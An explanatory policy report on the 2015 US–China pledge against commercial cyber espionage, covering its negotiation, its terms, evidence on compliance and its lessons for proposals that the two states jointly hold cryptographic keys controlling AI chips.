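# The 2015 US–China Cyber Espionage Agreement and What It Implies for Shared AI Chip Keys

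## What was the dispute over commercial hacking, and what are AI chip keys?

On 25 September 2015, US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The agreement was a set of political commitments, not a treaty. It followed more than two years of public accusations, criminal charges and threats of sanctions. People still disagree about how well the governments kept it.

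The agreement also bears on a newer proposal for controlling artificial intelligence. Advanced AI systems run on specialised chips, and some researchers have proposed chips that work only with the approval of whoever holds certain cryptographic keys. In principle, the United States and China could hold these keys jointly, giving each state part of the authority over the chips. Although a hacking pledge and a joint key have little in common technically, both ask a rival to refrain from something it could do in secret. A government that had promised not to steal trade secrets could still break into a company's network and hope that nobody traced the intrusion. Under a joint key arrangement, it could try to steal the other side's part of the key or keep a hidden way to run the chips without approval. In either case, the other side would have to discover the breach before it could respond.

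### Two kinds of espionage

US officials objected to commercial cyber espionage, not to spying as such. Commercial cyber espionage is hacking by or for a state to steal business secrets and give companies a competitive advantage. Security espionage is spying for military, political or intelligence purposes. The two can use identical techniques against the same victim, but they differ in why the state wants the information and who benefits from it.

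Obama explained the American position to a group of chief executives nine days before the agreement. In *Remarks to the Business Roundtable and a Question-and-Answer Session* (2015), he accepted that all states, including the United States, gather intelligence. He expected China to seek state secrets and records of presidential meetings, and said the United States would try to stop it. But he called stealing proprietary information from companies "an act of aggression that has to stop."

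The official reason for drawing the line there was fairness in trade. In *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*, Holder argued in 2014 that success in world markets should depend on a company's ability to innovate, not on a government's ability to steal for it. He added that the United States does not collect intelligence to give its own companies an advantage. The distinction also suited the US government, which could condemn the hacking of American companies while its own intelligence agencies continued to spy.

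Beijing long declined to accept the American distinction between kinds of hacking. Chinese officials denied hacking at all, so they had no reason to discuss which kinds were acceptable. After Xi made the pledge, analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted in *U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) that China appeared to be accepting the distinction for the first time.

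The line between economic and military espionage is also harder to draw than Obama's remarks suggest. In August 2014 US prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of technology related to three American military aircraft, the C-17, F-22 and F-35. The victims were companies and the designs had commercial value, but any air force would want them for military reasons. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the US security company FireEye, classed the case as economic espionage, though an intelligence officer could as easily call it military espionage.

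Much of the hacking that US officials complained about came from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, which answers to the Communist Party through the Party's Central Military Commission. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, ran separate operations. Both could use contractors, meaning private people or firms that supply tools or carry out intrusions for the state. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* gives a possible example. China reportedly arrested several hackers shortly before Xi's visit, and outside experts suggested that they had supplied malicious software to the PLA but were not PLA operators themselves. Attribution is the work of establishing which group, and which government if any, is behind an intrusion. Contractors make it harder because an investigator who identifies the contractor still has to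 show that the state ordered the job.

### From the APT1 report to the threat of sanctions

American officials had discussed Chinese hacking for years before 2013, but the wider public had heard little about it. In January of that year, the *New York Times* reported that intruders, allegedly from the Chinese military, had entered its network and targeted its reporters. A few weeks later, the US security company Mandiant published a more specific accusation. Its report *APT1* (2013) described a single group that had stolen data from at least 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. The stolen data included technology blueprints, manufacturing processes, pricing documents and senior managers' emails. The group kept its access to a victim's network for an average of 356 days, and in one case for almost five years.

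Mandiant identified the group as Unit 61398 of the PLA, part of the General Staff department responsible for signals intelligence. The evidence was circumstantial but extensive. Over two years, Mandiant observed 1,905 logins by the group to the computers it used for attacks. In 1,849 of them, the operator's machine had a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. Of the 832 internet addresses behind the logins, 817 were traced to China. Mandiant traced the activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which served the district where Unit 61398 occupies a twelve-storey building. The company acknowledged, but thought it unlikely, that a second secret organisation of mainland Chinese speakers with similar resources could be doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

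The chairs of both congressional intelligence committees, who had access to classified information, endorsed Mandiant's findings. Their endorsement matters because Mandiant sells security services and gained publicity from the report, so its word alone might not settle the matter. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the accusations irresponsible and unprofessional. The report is important to the history of the 2015 agreement because it showed that a private company could use unclassified evidence to attribute a long campaign to a named military unit. This took Mandiant years, and in 2010 it had still written that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved.

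The US government had little time to make use of this. The Pentagon accused the Chinese military directly in its annual report of May 2013, and Obama was preparing to raise the issue with Xi at a summit in June when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about American intelligence operations. FireEye later bought Mandiant and, in a review of these events, judged that the leaks drew public attention away from Chinese hacking and weakened whatever leverage the United States had. In 2014, an editorial in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, cited Snowden's disclosures as proof of American hypocrisy.

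On 19 May 2014 the US government announced that a Pennsylvania grand jury had indicted five officers of Unit 61398, the first US charges against known state actors for hacking. The victims were five companies and a trade union, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* links most of the thefts to particular business dealings. In 2010 the nuclear company Westinghouse was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned enterprise. According to the charges, one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for pipes and pipe supports, and later the emails of executives who dealt with the enterprise. In 2012 another officer allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including cash-flow figures and legal advice about trade litigation, at about the time the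 US Commerce Department found that Chinese producers were selling below fair value.

Prosecutors chose these cases carefully, since a solar company's legal advice has no obvious military use. They also alleged that the army's Unit 61398 assigned one of the five officers to do programming work for a state-owned enterprise between 2006 and at least 2009, including work on a "secret" database of corporate intelligence on the iron and steel industries. These claims all remain accusations, as the department itself noted. China immediately summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* (2014).

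An indictment is unlikely to bring another country's serving officers to trial, but sanctions can also target the companies that profit from the theft. Obama's *Executive Order 13694* (2015), signed on 1 April, allowed the Treasury to freeze the US property of anyone responsible for major cyber theft of trade secrets "for commercial or competitive advantage," and barred such people from entering the country. It also covered any business outside the United States that used trade secrets it knew had been stolen this way, if the theft posed a significant threat to the United States. Chinese firms that used stolen secrets now risked losing their American customers and access to their American bank accounts.

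That same month the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of federal employees, discovered that intruders had stolen personnel data. OPM (2015) put the number of people affected at 4.2 million, and announced in July that a separate but related breach had exposed files from background investigations for security clearances. These files are valuable to a foreign intelligence service because they can record a person's mental health and financial history. Together the two breaches were far larger than anything in the 2014 indictment; Segal puts the number of people affected at 22 million. US officials pointed to China, which denied involvement, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Weighing Sanctions Against China for Hacking* (2015).

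American officials applied their own distinction to the OPM breach, even though doing so hurt them somewhat politically. The administration treated the breach as close to legitimate espionage, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said he "kind of salutes" the hackers. The April sanctions order is consistent with this, since it covers the theft of personal identifiers only when the thief seeks commercial advantage or private financial gain.

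By late August the administration was preparing to use the order. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, quoted a *Washington Post* story about a package of "unprecedented economic sanctions" against Chinese companies and individuals that had benefited from cyber theft. Fortune (2015) noted that a decision could come within two weeks, on the eve of Xi's first state visit to Washington. In his speech of 16 September, Obama said the government was preparing measures to get China's attention, but he hoped to settle the matter without them. On the same day, Hackett (2015), in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*, described reports that the administration would not impose the sanctions before the visit. The administration could still impose them later, but the Treasury had not named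 anyone under the order when Xi arrived.

### Firmware, signing keys and key shares

The proposal for AI chips builds on a security feature they already have. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, needs firmware to run. Firmware is the low-level software that starts the chip and controls how it operates. As *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out, a firmware update can change what a chip does without a physical redesign. This is useful to the manufacturer, but an attacker could also exploit it if the chip accepted firmware from anyone.

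Nvidia prevents this with digital signatures. The manufacturer uses a signing key, which is a very large secret number, to compute a short string of data called a signature from the firmware. Anyone can check the signature with a mathematically paired number called the public key, but cannot practically use that key to forge one. When the H100 powers on, a security component checks the firmware before the chip may start. If somebody has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not boot. The chip also records the oldest firmware version it may accept, so that an attacker cannot reinstall an old release with known flaws.

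Whoever controls the signing key therefore controls what the chip will run. Petrie (2024) warns in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that anyone who steals the manufacturer's key can make modified firmware look genuine. A dishonest employee might not need to steal the key, since a back door slipped into an official release would carry a valid signature.

Today the chip's designer normally holds this authority alone. Cryptography offers a way to divide it. Let the signing key be a number *s*, choose a second number *a* at random, and consider the line

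f(x) = s + ax,

with all arithmetic wrapping around at some large prime number. The first party receives f(1), the second f(2) and the third f(3). Each of these values is a key share. Two points are enough to fix a line, so any two parties could recover the key; the first and second, for instance, would find that 2f(1) − f(2) = s. A party with only one point learns nothing, because a line through that point exists for every possible value of *s*.

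Reconstructing the key would be unwise, because whoever combined the shares could keep a copy. Threshold signing avoids this. Each party uses its share to compute a partial signature, and enough partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature that the chip can check, so the complete key never has to exist in one place. Requiring two out of two shares gives each party a veto, while requiring two out of three would let either state sign with the help of a third party and without the other state. A simpler method with much the same effect is to give each party its own complete key and have the chip require several signatures.

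The mathematics does not remove every need for trust, because someone has to generate the key or the shares, and a party that did this alone could keep the whole key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists secure key generation among the unsolved problems of using hardware that one side designed and the other does not trust.

### Keys that report and keys that disable

Proposals for chip keys cover two very different powers. Some keys only let a chip report on itself, and the chip keeps working whatever the report contains. A chip can hold a private key and use it to sign statements about, for example, its firmware version. It can also help prove where it is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines the usual method, in which a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Signals cannot travel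 faster than light, so a quick answer means that the chip is near the server. But if an attacker extracts the chip's key, another device can answer in its place and give a false location, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

Location reporting is the part of this field closest to practical use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to run software that assesses whether their chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks, but it was still a bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

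Other keys can limit a chip or stop it. In Petrie's licensing scheme for existing chips, a regulator signs a small file that allows one named chip a fixed amount of work. The paper's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip counts down as it runs, and at zero it halts until it receives a new licence. The holder of the licence key can therefore stop the chip by not signing new licences, without sending it a command.

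*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design that would build this check into the hardware, in thousands of small circuits spread across each chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. The paper recommends that several independent parties cooperate in using the licence keys, so that a single theft does not unlock everything. It does not specify who those parties should be, but mentions countries in an international agreement as one option. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop working permanently, which is a risk for any state that depends on them.

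The key that signs firmware is also a disabling key, and in some designs it can override the others. In the 2024 scheme, the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could issue an update that replaced the regulator's key or deleted the licence check. If the United States and China shared the licence key but an American company kept sole control of the firmware key, China would have reason to doubt that sharing the licence key gave it much control.

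The US and China have no shared-key regime. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Neither measure gives either state authority over the other's chips. The technology is also immature. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed for verifying compliance with AI agreements still needed years of research and development.

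## What exactly was promised, and what would have broken the promise?

### The talks with Meng Jianzhu

The two sides did much of the bargaining before Xi arrived. His special envoy, Meng Jianzhu, was in Washington from 9 to 12 September 2015. Meng headed the Communist Party commission that oversees China's domestic security agencies. According to The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson hosted him and arranged for his delegation to meet officials from the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the State, Justice and Treasury departments. The Treasury would have imposed the sanctions Washington was then threatening.

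The fullest account of the talks comes from the Los Angeles Times (2017), whose sources included two former US officials who took part. Meng brought word from Xi that China was willing to stop using state resources to steal American business secrets. The details were still unsettled on the evening of 11 September, and Meng was due to fly home the next day. About two dozen officials and interpreters met in a hotel that night and worked until three in the morning.

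The Americans wanted Xi to state publicly that China would not help companies steal intellectual property. China had always denied doing so, and promising not to could sound like a confession. The request nearly ended the talks, but Beijing eventually accepted it. The US side said privately that it would not pursue sanctions. The day after the summit, Goldsmith wrote on the legal site Lawfare that Washington had probably made a concession it did not announce.

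Chinese accounts describe the same meetings as talks about crime. China Daily (2015) reported an "important consensus" on combating cyber crimes. According to China's Foreign Ministry, Meng called for more trust and cooperation on cybersecurity (The Diplomat, 2015). In *中美经济网络间谍争端的冲突根源与调适路径*, a Chinese-language study of the dispute, Wang (2016) argues that this framing suited both sides and prepared the way for the presidents' agreement. This is plausible because a government can offer to help fight crime without admitting that it commits any.

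The agreement the negotiators reached in the hotel was still secret in 2017, so anyone judging the promise has to rely on what the two governments published.

### The published terms

Bruce McConnell's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* notes that the governments issued parallel statements on 25 September. At their joint press conference, Obama called the result a "common understanding". It had no legal force, and Peter Mattis, in *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation* (2015), thought even "agreement" was too formal a word. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*, general international law placed no serious restrictions on espionage and did not distinguish economic spying from the traditional kind. Breaking the 2015 agreement would therefore have meant breaking a promise, but it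 probably would not have violated international law.

The American text is the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on Xi's visit. In its central clause, each government promises that it will not "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", a term that covers trade secrets and private company data. The ban applies only to theft carried out "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors." The clause does not specify the victim's nationality, so, read literally, it prohibits China from stealing from German companies as well as American ones.

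Under another clause, each side should respond in good time when the other asks for information or assistance about malicious cyber activity. Both also agreed to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and reduce malicious activity from their territory, and to report back the results "as appropriate". McConnell saw this as the beginnings of a way to check compliance. Goldsmith was less impressed, because the duty to cooperate applies only as far as national laws allow, which makes it easy for either government to refuse.

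The commitments on norms, meaning shared expectations about how states should behave, were mild. The two sides promised to work together to identify and promote norms, and agreed to set up a group of senior experts. They also welcomed a July 2015 report in which a UN group of governmental experts from 20 countries agreed that international law applies in cyberspace and that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. According to McConnell, "welcome" in diplomatic language is stronger than "note" but much weaker than "endorse".

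The last clause created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security would lead for the United States, with the FBI and the intelligence agencies taking part. A Chinese official of ministerial rank would lead a team from the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the state internet office. The two sides would meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. McConnell called the 2015 meeting the most measurable commitment.

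The fact sheet gave the high-level dialogue the task of reviewing how quickly and how well each side answered requests for help. It did not ask the dialogue to decide whether anyone had broken the theft pledge. The hotline was meant for escalating problems that came up in handling those requests, though press reports described it as a line for emergencies.

Its Chinese members were also poorly placed to investigate American complaints. The MSS was a member although it ran intrusions of its own, and the PLA was not represented. Mattis regarded the army as one of the main culprits in commercial theft, and pointed out that neither the MSS nor the Ministry of Public Security has authority to enter a PLA compound to investigate or arrest anyone. An American complaint about an army unit would therefore go to officials who could not look into it.

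### Where the Chinese statement differed

For two days it was unclear whether China had accepted the American wording. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi promises through an interpreter that neither government will engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, but the phrase about competitive advantage is missing. This made Goldsmith wonder whether Xi had only repeated China's old position that it opposes all hacking. He dropped that doubt in *Correction/Update* (2015), after Segal pointed him to the Chinese list of outcomes. Item 48 of that list, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), gives the theft pledge in the same English words as the White House.

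The Chinese text includes a possessive that the English lacks. In China Daily's bilingual *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), the forbidden purpose in the Chinese is to give an advantage to "their" (其) companies or commercial sectors. Under that wording, a state that stole secrets to help only a foreign company might not break the promise. That would be an odd thing to do, so the difference matters little in practice.

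Xi made the broadest version of the promise in a speech in Seattle three days before the summit. He said China's government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form", nor "encourage or support such attempts by anyone." That promise does not include the word "knowingly" and is not limited to hacking. In the same passage, Xi also called the hacking of government networks a crime. Goldsmith (2015) singled out this passage in *The Most Interesting Sentence About Cyber in Xi's Speech*. The negotiated text, which both governments agreed to, is much narrower than the speech.

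Several commentators thought Beijing conceded nothing by making the promise. McConnell observed that it restated what both governments already claimed to do. Mattis argued that a state which denies stealing intellectual property gives up nothing by promising not to steal it, and hoped that the Chinese side had at least admitted the thefts in private. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) went further and judged that Xi had outmanoeuvred Obama with his denial. These are good reasons to doubt China's sincerity in 2015, but a later theft would still break the promise, whether or not China had admitted to earlier ones.

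### "Knowingly support" and "intent"

An MSS officer who steals a drug formula on orders is plainly conducting theft. It is less clear whether the pledge covers theft by private hackers. Goldsmith asked whether a government "supports" theft if it knows about the hackers and leaves them alone, and he read the pledge as not covering thefts that a government merely knows about. Obama took a similar view at the press conference. Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone in a country of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, and said he hoped Xi would show that the Chinese state was not sponsoring such thefts and would enforce the law against private hackers who came to its attention.

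The word "knowingly" makes the promise easier still to keep on paper. An official who pays a contractor for access to foreign networks and avoids asking what else the contractor copies may be able to say he did not know. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2018) suggested that the word may have encouraged Chinese operations to become more deniable. The clause on investigations could have limited this excuse. If American investigators had sent Beijing a hacker's name and the evidence against him, officials who kept helping him could hardly have claimed ignorance. But the United States would have had to disclose what it knew, and perhaps how it had found out.

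The intent requirement causes more trouble. As Goldsmith pointed out, a state can take a company's secrets for other reasons, such as national or economic security or law enforcement, and the United States apparently does so. Mattis added that China's large apparatus for collecting foreign science and technology exists to promote national development, not to help particular companies compete. A Chinese official could sincerely believe that stealing a process for making turbine blades served the nation, even though a Chinese manufacturer would end up using it. The phrase "commercial sectors" partly weakens this defence, since an accuser need not name a favoured company if the theft was meant to help a whole industry.

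Neither leader explained exactly which spying the agreement prohibited. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, thinks this omission may be one reason the understanding later eroded.

### What an accuser must show

Taken together, these words set four conditions. An accusation fails if any one of them is missing.

| What an accuser must show | Where it comes from in the pledge | What would not be enough |
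|---|---|---|
| An intrusion took valuable business data | "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" | A break-in with no sign that files left the network |
| A state actor did it or knowingly supported it | "conduct or knowingly support" | An attack launched from Chinese territory |
| The purpose was commercial | "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" | The fact that the victim was a company |
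| It happened after the pledge | "will" | An older theft that came to light after September 2015 |

McConnell pointed out at the time that even if attacks from Chinese territory did not decline, the United States would need evidence that the Chinese government was involved before it could claim a violation.

Whether an intrusion broke the promise depends on when the data was taken. The Shanghai group that Mandiant tracked had stayed in its victims' networks for almost a year on average, so a company that found intruders in early 2016 might have been looking at a break-in from early 2015, before the agreement. An intruder who entered in 2014 and was still copying files in 2016 would have broken the promise in 2016. A Chinese company that kept using designs stolen in 2013 would not have put its government in breach, because the clause forbids theft but not the later use of what was stolen.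 Obama still kept the option of punishing older thefts. He told Xi that the United States would use sanctions and its other tools against cyber criminals "either retrospectively or prospectively."

Wang's standard is stricter. He defines economic cyber espionage as breaking into a network, stealing data and gaining commercially, and he requires an accuser to establish that the thief profited from the stolen secrets. He found Mandiant's report inadequate by that standard because it did not show how the secrets reached Chinese companies, which companies gained or what the victims lost. Under the 2015 text, the test is the thief's intent, so a theft would break the promise even if the company that received the files could not use them. The difference is smaller in practice, because later use by a competitor is often the best evidence of the thief's intent.

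A breach also requires all four conditions to hold. If an analyst is 90 per cent sure of each one and the four judgements are independent, the analyst can be only about 66 per cent sure that a breach occurred (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real judgements are seldom independent, since knowing who carried out an intrusion usually gives some indication of why, but the doubts still add up.

### Three test cases

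Suppose that in 2017 MSS officers copy satellite navigation software from an American company that sells it to makers of farm machinery and of guided weapons. State involvement, the loss of data and the date are all clear, so whether the theft broke the pledge depends on its purpose. If the code turns up in the products of a Chinese tractor company, the accuser has a good case. If it goes to a military laboratory, the theft is security espionage, which the agreement did not forbid. It might well go to both, and the pledge does not specify whether a commercial purpose must be the only one, the main one or just one among several. An American lawyer would argue that any commercial purpose is enough, while a Chinese lawyer could reply that a real military need takes the theft outside the promise. Burke suggests that Chinese leaders may see the theft of such dual-use technology this way.

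A contractor might break into foreign ministries for the MSS by day, and at night steal a chemical formula and sell it to a manufacturer. The theft is commercial, but whether China has broken its pledge depends on what his MSS handlers know and do. If they know nothing of the night work, China has not broken the theft pledge, though it would owe the United States help with an investigation. If they know and look away, the case falls into the gap that Goldsmith identified. If they let him use MSS tools for his private jobs, or protect him from the police so he can keep working, this is hard to describe as anything except knowing support. The victim's engineers might see the same malware and servers in all three cases, and only an intelligence service or a defector is likely to know which one happened.

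The third case is a theft from an American defence firm. If the intruders took the design of a radar, this would usually be security espionage. But defence firms also compete for export orders, sometimes against Chinese firms, as Mattis noted. If the intruders copied the firm's planned bid price for a foreign contract and passed it to a Chinese rival, they would have broken the promise. The victim's line of business is therefore a poor guide to whether the promise was broken, and an accuser has to know which files the intruders took and, if possible, who received them.

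### What the pledge left out

The largest omission is espionage for national security. Neither leader announced an exemption for it, but no clause in the text forbids it, and Burke describes a tacit recognition on both sides that such hacking would continue. A repeat of the OPM breach would not have violated the theft pledge, regardless of what Xi had said in Seattle about hacking government networks.

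The pledge also covers only theft that is "cyber-enabled". It does not cover an engineer who photographs blueprints for a Chinese competitor, even if an intelligence officer recruited him. Nor does it cover a Chinese regulator who makes an American company hand over its technology as a condition of entering the market. A state that gave up hacking could use these other methods to get the same secrets.

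The two governments touched on these practices in a separate White House *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations, released the same day, and the Chinese list has matching items. In it, both countries affirm that states "should not" misappropriate intellectual property by any means to help their companies. This would cover the recruited engineer, but "should not" affirms a principle, whereas the cyber clause uses "will". Both countries also committed not to advance "generally applicable" policies that require technology transfer as a condition of doing business. An official who privately pressured one company could argue that he had applied no general policy.

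The agreement provided for no inspectors or penalties, though the United States could still impose sanctions under its own law. It did not oblige either side to open its records, or give any outside body the power to rule on a complaint. Obama promised only to watch whether actions followed words. Clapper advised trusting but verifying, and Mattis explained why verification would be so hard. American agencies would almost certainly have to spy on Chinese companies to learn whether stolen data had reached them, and Beijing would have to trust Washington not to pass what it found to American competitors.

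### Parallel pledges and the 2017 reaffirmation

Other governments soon wanted the same promise. China reached a similar agreement with Britain after the American one, and the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation reported that Germany would sign its own in 2016. Australia followed in April 2017. Read literally, the American text already protected these countries' companies, but Britain and Germany had no standing to complain under it because China had made that promise to the United States.

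The widest version of the promise came in November 2015, when the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met at Antalya in Turkey. Burke calls their wording almost identical to the American and Chinese text and doubts that the G20 would have adopted it without the bilateral agreement. According to the G20 communiqué, no country "should conduct or support" such theft. This wording drops "knowingly", which leaves a government less room to plead ignorance, but "should" is weaker than the "will" that Obama and Xi had used.

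The agreement was only a political commitment between two leaders, so it was uncertain whether it would survive when one of them left office. In December 2016, six weeks before the end of Obama's presidency, his national security adviser, Susan Rice, told the Chinese state councillor Guo Shengkun that it was important to adhere fully to the 2015 commitments, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). Burke raises the possibility that Xi saw the understanding as a personal one with Obama, which lapsed when Donald Trump took over. But in October 2017, at the first meeting of a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, Chinese officials and the Trump administration agreed to keep implementing the 2015 commitments, including the theft pledge, so China could not easily argue after that date that the promise had expired with Obama's term.

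## Who judged compliance, and did intrusions really fall?

### No agreed referee

Obama and Xi appointed nobody to judge whether the two governments were keeping the theft pledge. Mussington (2015) raised this problem less than two months after the summit in *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. He asked what sort of agreement the countries had made if neither side sought to verify it. The countries had not settled the definitions either, so it was unclear, for instance, whether the pledge protected operating data from critical infrastructure such as a power grid or left it a legitimate target for foreign intelligence services.

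Mussington envisioned a compliance framework with agreed facts, agreed definitions and a procedure for discussing disputes, even if it could not resolve them. The framework would have to detect changes in how hackers behaved after the pledge, and in the servers and other equipment they attacked from. It would also have to deal with intrusions that China had begun before the pledge and not yet stopped. Mussington expected investigators to keep finding these, and he thought an agreed procedure could keep the discoveries from damaging relations. He considered whether the governments had quietly agreed on something like this, but saw little reason to think so.

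In practice, the US government and private security companies judged compliance. The government could act on its conclusions by imposing sanctions, and the legal site Just Security expected it to treat even a refusal to help with particular investigations as a violation. But its best evidence was secret, so anyone without a security clearance had to rely on what officials said. The political science site Good Authority pointed out that the government would find it hard to release the kind of detail that might convince other states that China was cheating.

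Security companies could publish what they found, and Mussington thought they might supply the baseline that governments lacked. However, they mainly saw their own customers' networks, and they had a commercial interest in the counts because they sold protection against the same hackers.

The new ministerial dialogue met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists the dialogue's results, which include guidelines for requesting help, a tabletop exercise and a status report on cybercrime cases. These may have helped officials handle individual cases, but none of the listed results is a joint finding on whether either government had stolen trade secrets.

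### CrowdStrike's early accusation

Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the US security company CrowdStrike, welcomed the pledge on the day it was announced, calling it "a watershed moment" in a company post. Three and a half weeks later, CrowdStrike published evidence that Chinese hackers had carried on. "We've seen no change in behavior," Alperovitch told the Associated Press. CrowdStrike's software had blocked intrusions at five technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies, according to *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015). The company's timeline showed 11 attempts, and Addady (2015) noted that the first came on 26 September, before Xi had left the United States.

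CrowdStrike was highly confident that several Chinese groups were responsible, including Deep Panda, which other researchers have linked to the Chinese military. But Dilanian (2015) reported in *Cybersecurity firm* that the company did not name the victims or explain in detail how it had identified the hackers. A senior Obama administration official declined to comment on CrowdStrike's conclusions but did not dispute them.

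Even if CrowdStrike identified the hackers correctly, it had not shown a breach of the pledge. Its software stopped them before they took any secrets, and the company inferred their purpose from the victims' industries. The emptywheel blog post *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof* objected that states have good security reasons to hack technology companies, citing the American hacking of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Drug companies can be security targets too. A leaked 2009 State Department cable listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure, so a Chinese agency might view foreign drug makers the same way.

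The objection is right that the 11 attempts don't prove commercial spying. But unless all 11 sought security information, some groups were still trying to steal business secrets in the weeks after Xi's promise. That would mean either no order to stop had gone out or it had not reached everyone.

CrowdStrike also had a commercial reason to publish its findings. Alperovitch told Fortune that some customers thought the deal meant they could worry less about Chinese hackers, and that the company published to correct them.

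The company's view later changed. In Axios' *China broke hacking pact before new tariff fight* (2018), Alperovitch said that the hacking had never entirely stopped but that "the reductions were significant". In October 2015 he had publicly denied any change, so his later statement is fairly good evidence that hacking fell after that.

### FireEye's count

Most outside judgements of the pledge rest on a single study, which FireEye published in June 2016. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. Between February 2013 and May 2016, it found 262 network compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network). Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries, most often Britain and Japan.

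FireEye's definition is broader than the pledge. It counted break-ins even if the intruders took nothing, and it included attacks on public bodies as well as companies. The figures therefore measured Chinese hacking in general, including security espionage that the pledge allowed. Press reports often failed to make this clear. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), for example, described the figures as a count of commercial attacks.

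FireEye charted the number of compromises active each month, which peaked at just over 70 in September 2013, according to MIT Technology Review. FireEye's analysts told FCW (*Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*) that the number was still above 70 in April 2014 and below five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that the decline began in mid-2014 and was steepest in the summer of 2015. Only about 10 compromises were active by the start of September 2015, so roughly nine-tenths of the fall came before Obama and Xi announced the agreement. FireEye suspected that Beijing might have arranged the summer drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

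Thirteen groups continued to break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. In April and May 2016, three of them entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. Another installed a back door, a hidden way to get back in, at an American healthcare organisation. A group that had first entered an American software company in December 2012 returned in early 2016 and looked at files on a navigation project, but did not copy them.

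FireEye described ten such cases but did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of them. The closest to a theft was at an American technology company, where intruders active between August 2015 and March 2016 compressed data about navigation software, probably to remove it. FireEye acknowledged that it could not classify thefts of such dual-use data without knowing how the thieves would use it. These cases are suspicious, but the evidence does not show that they meet all four conditions for a breach. Asked about the study, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that China opposed and cracked down on commercial cyber espionage "in all forms" (Carrier Management, 2016).

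FireEye sells protection against hackers and gains little by reporting a decline in hacking, which makes its finding somewhat more credible. But a decline also gave its managers an excuse for disappointing results. *Cybersecurity Firm FireEye Blames Tanking Stock On U.S.-China Hacking Deal* (Hackett, 2015) reports that the company's shares fell 23 per cent in a day in November 2015 after it announced weak third-quarter billings, which its chief executive partly blamed on the pledge. The pledge came five days before the quarter ended, so it can hardly explain much of the shortfall, though a decline that began in 2014 might. Three other security companies said at the time that they had not seen attacks subside.

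### Symantec, US officials and the arrests

The security company Symantec counted detections of malware used by espionage groups it believed were based in China. According to its *Internet Security Threat Report* (2017), infections fell considerably "almost immediately" after the agreement, kept falling over the following months and were still low at the end of 2016.

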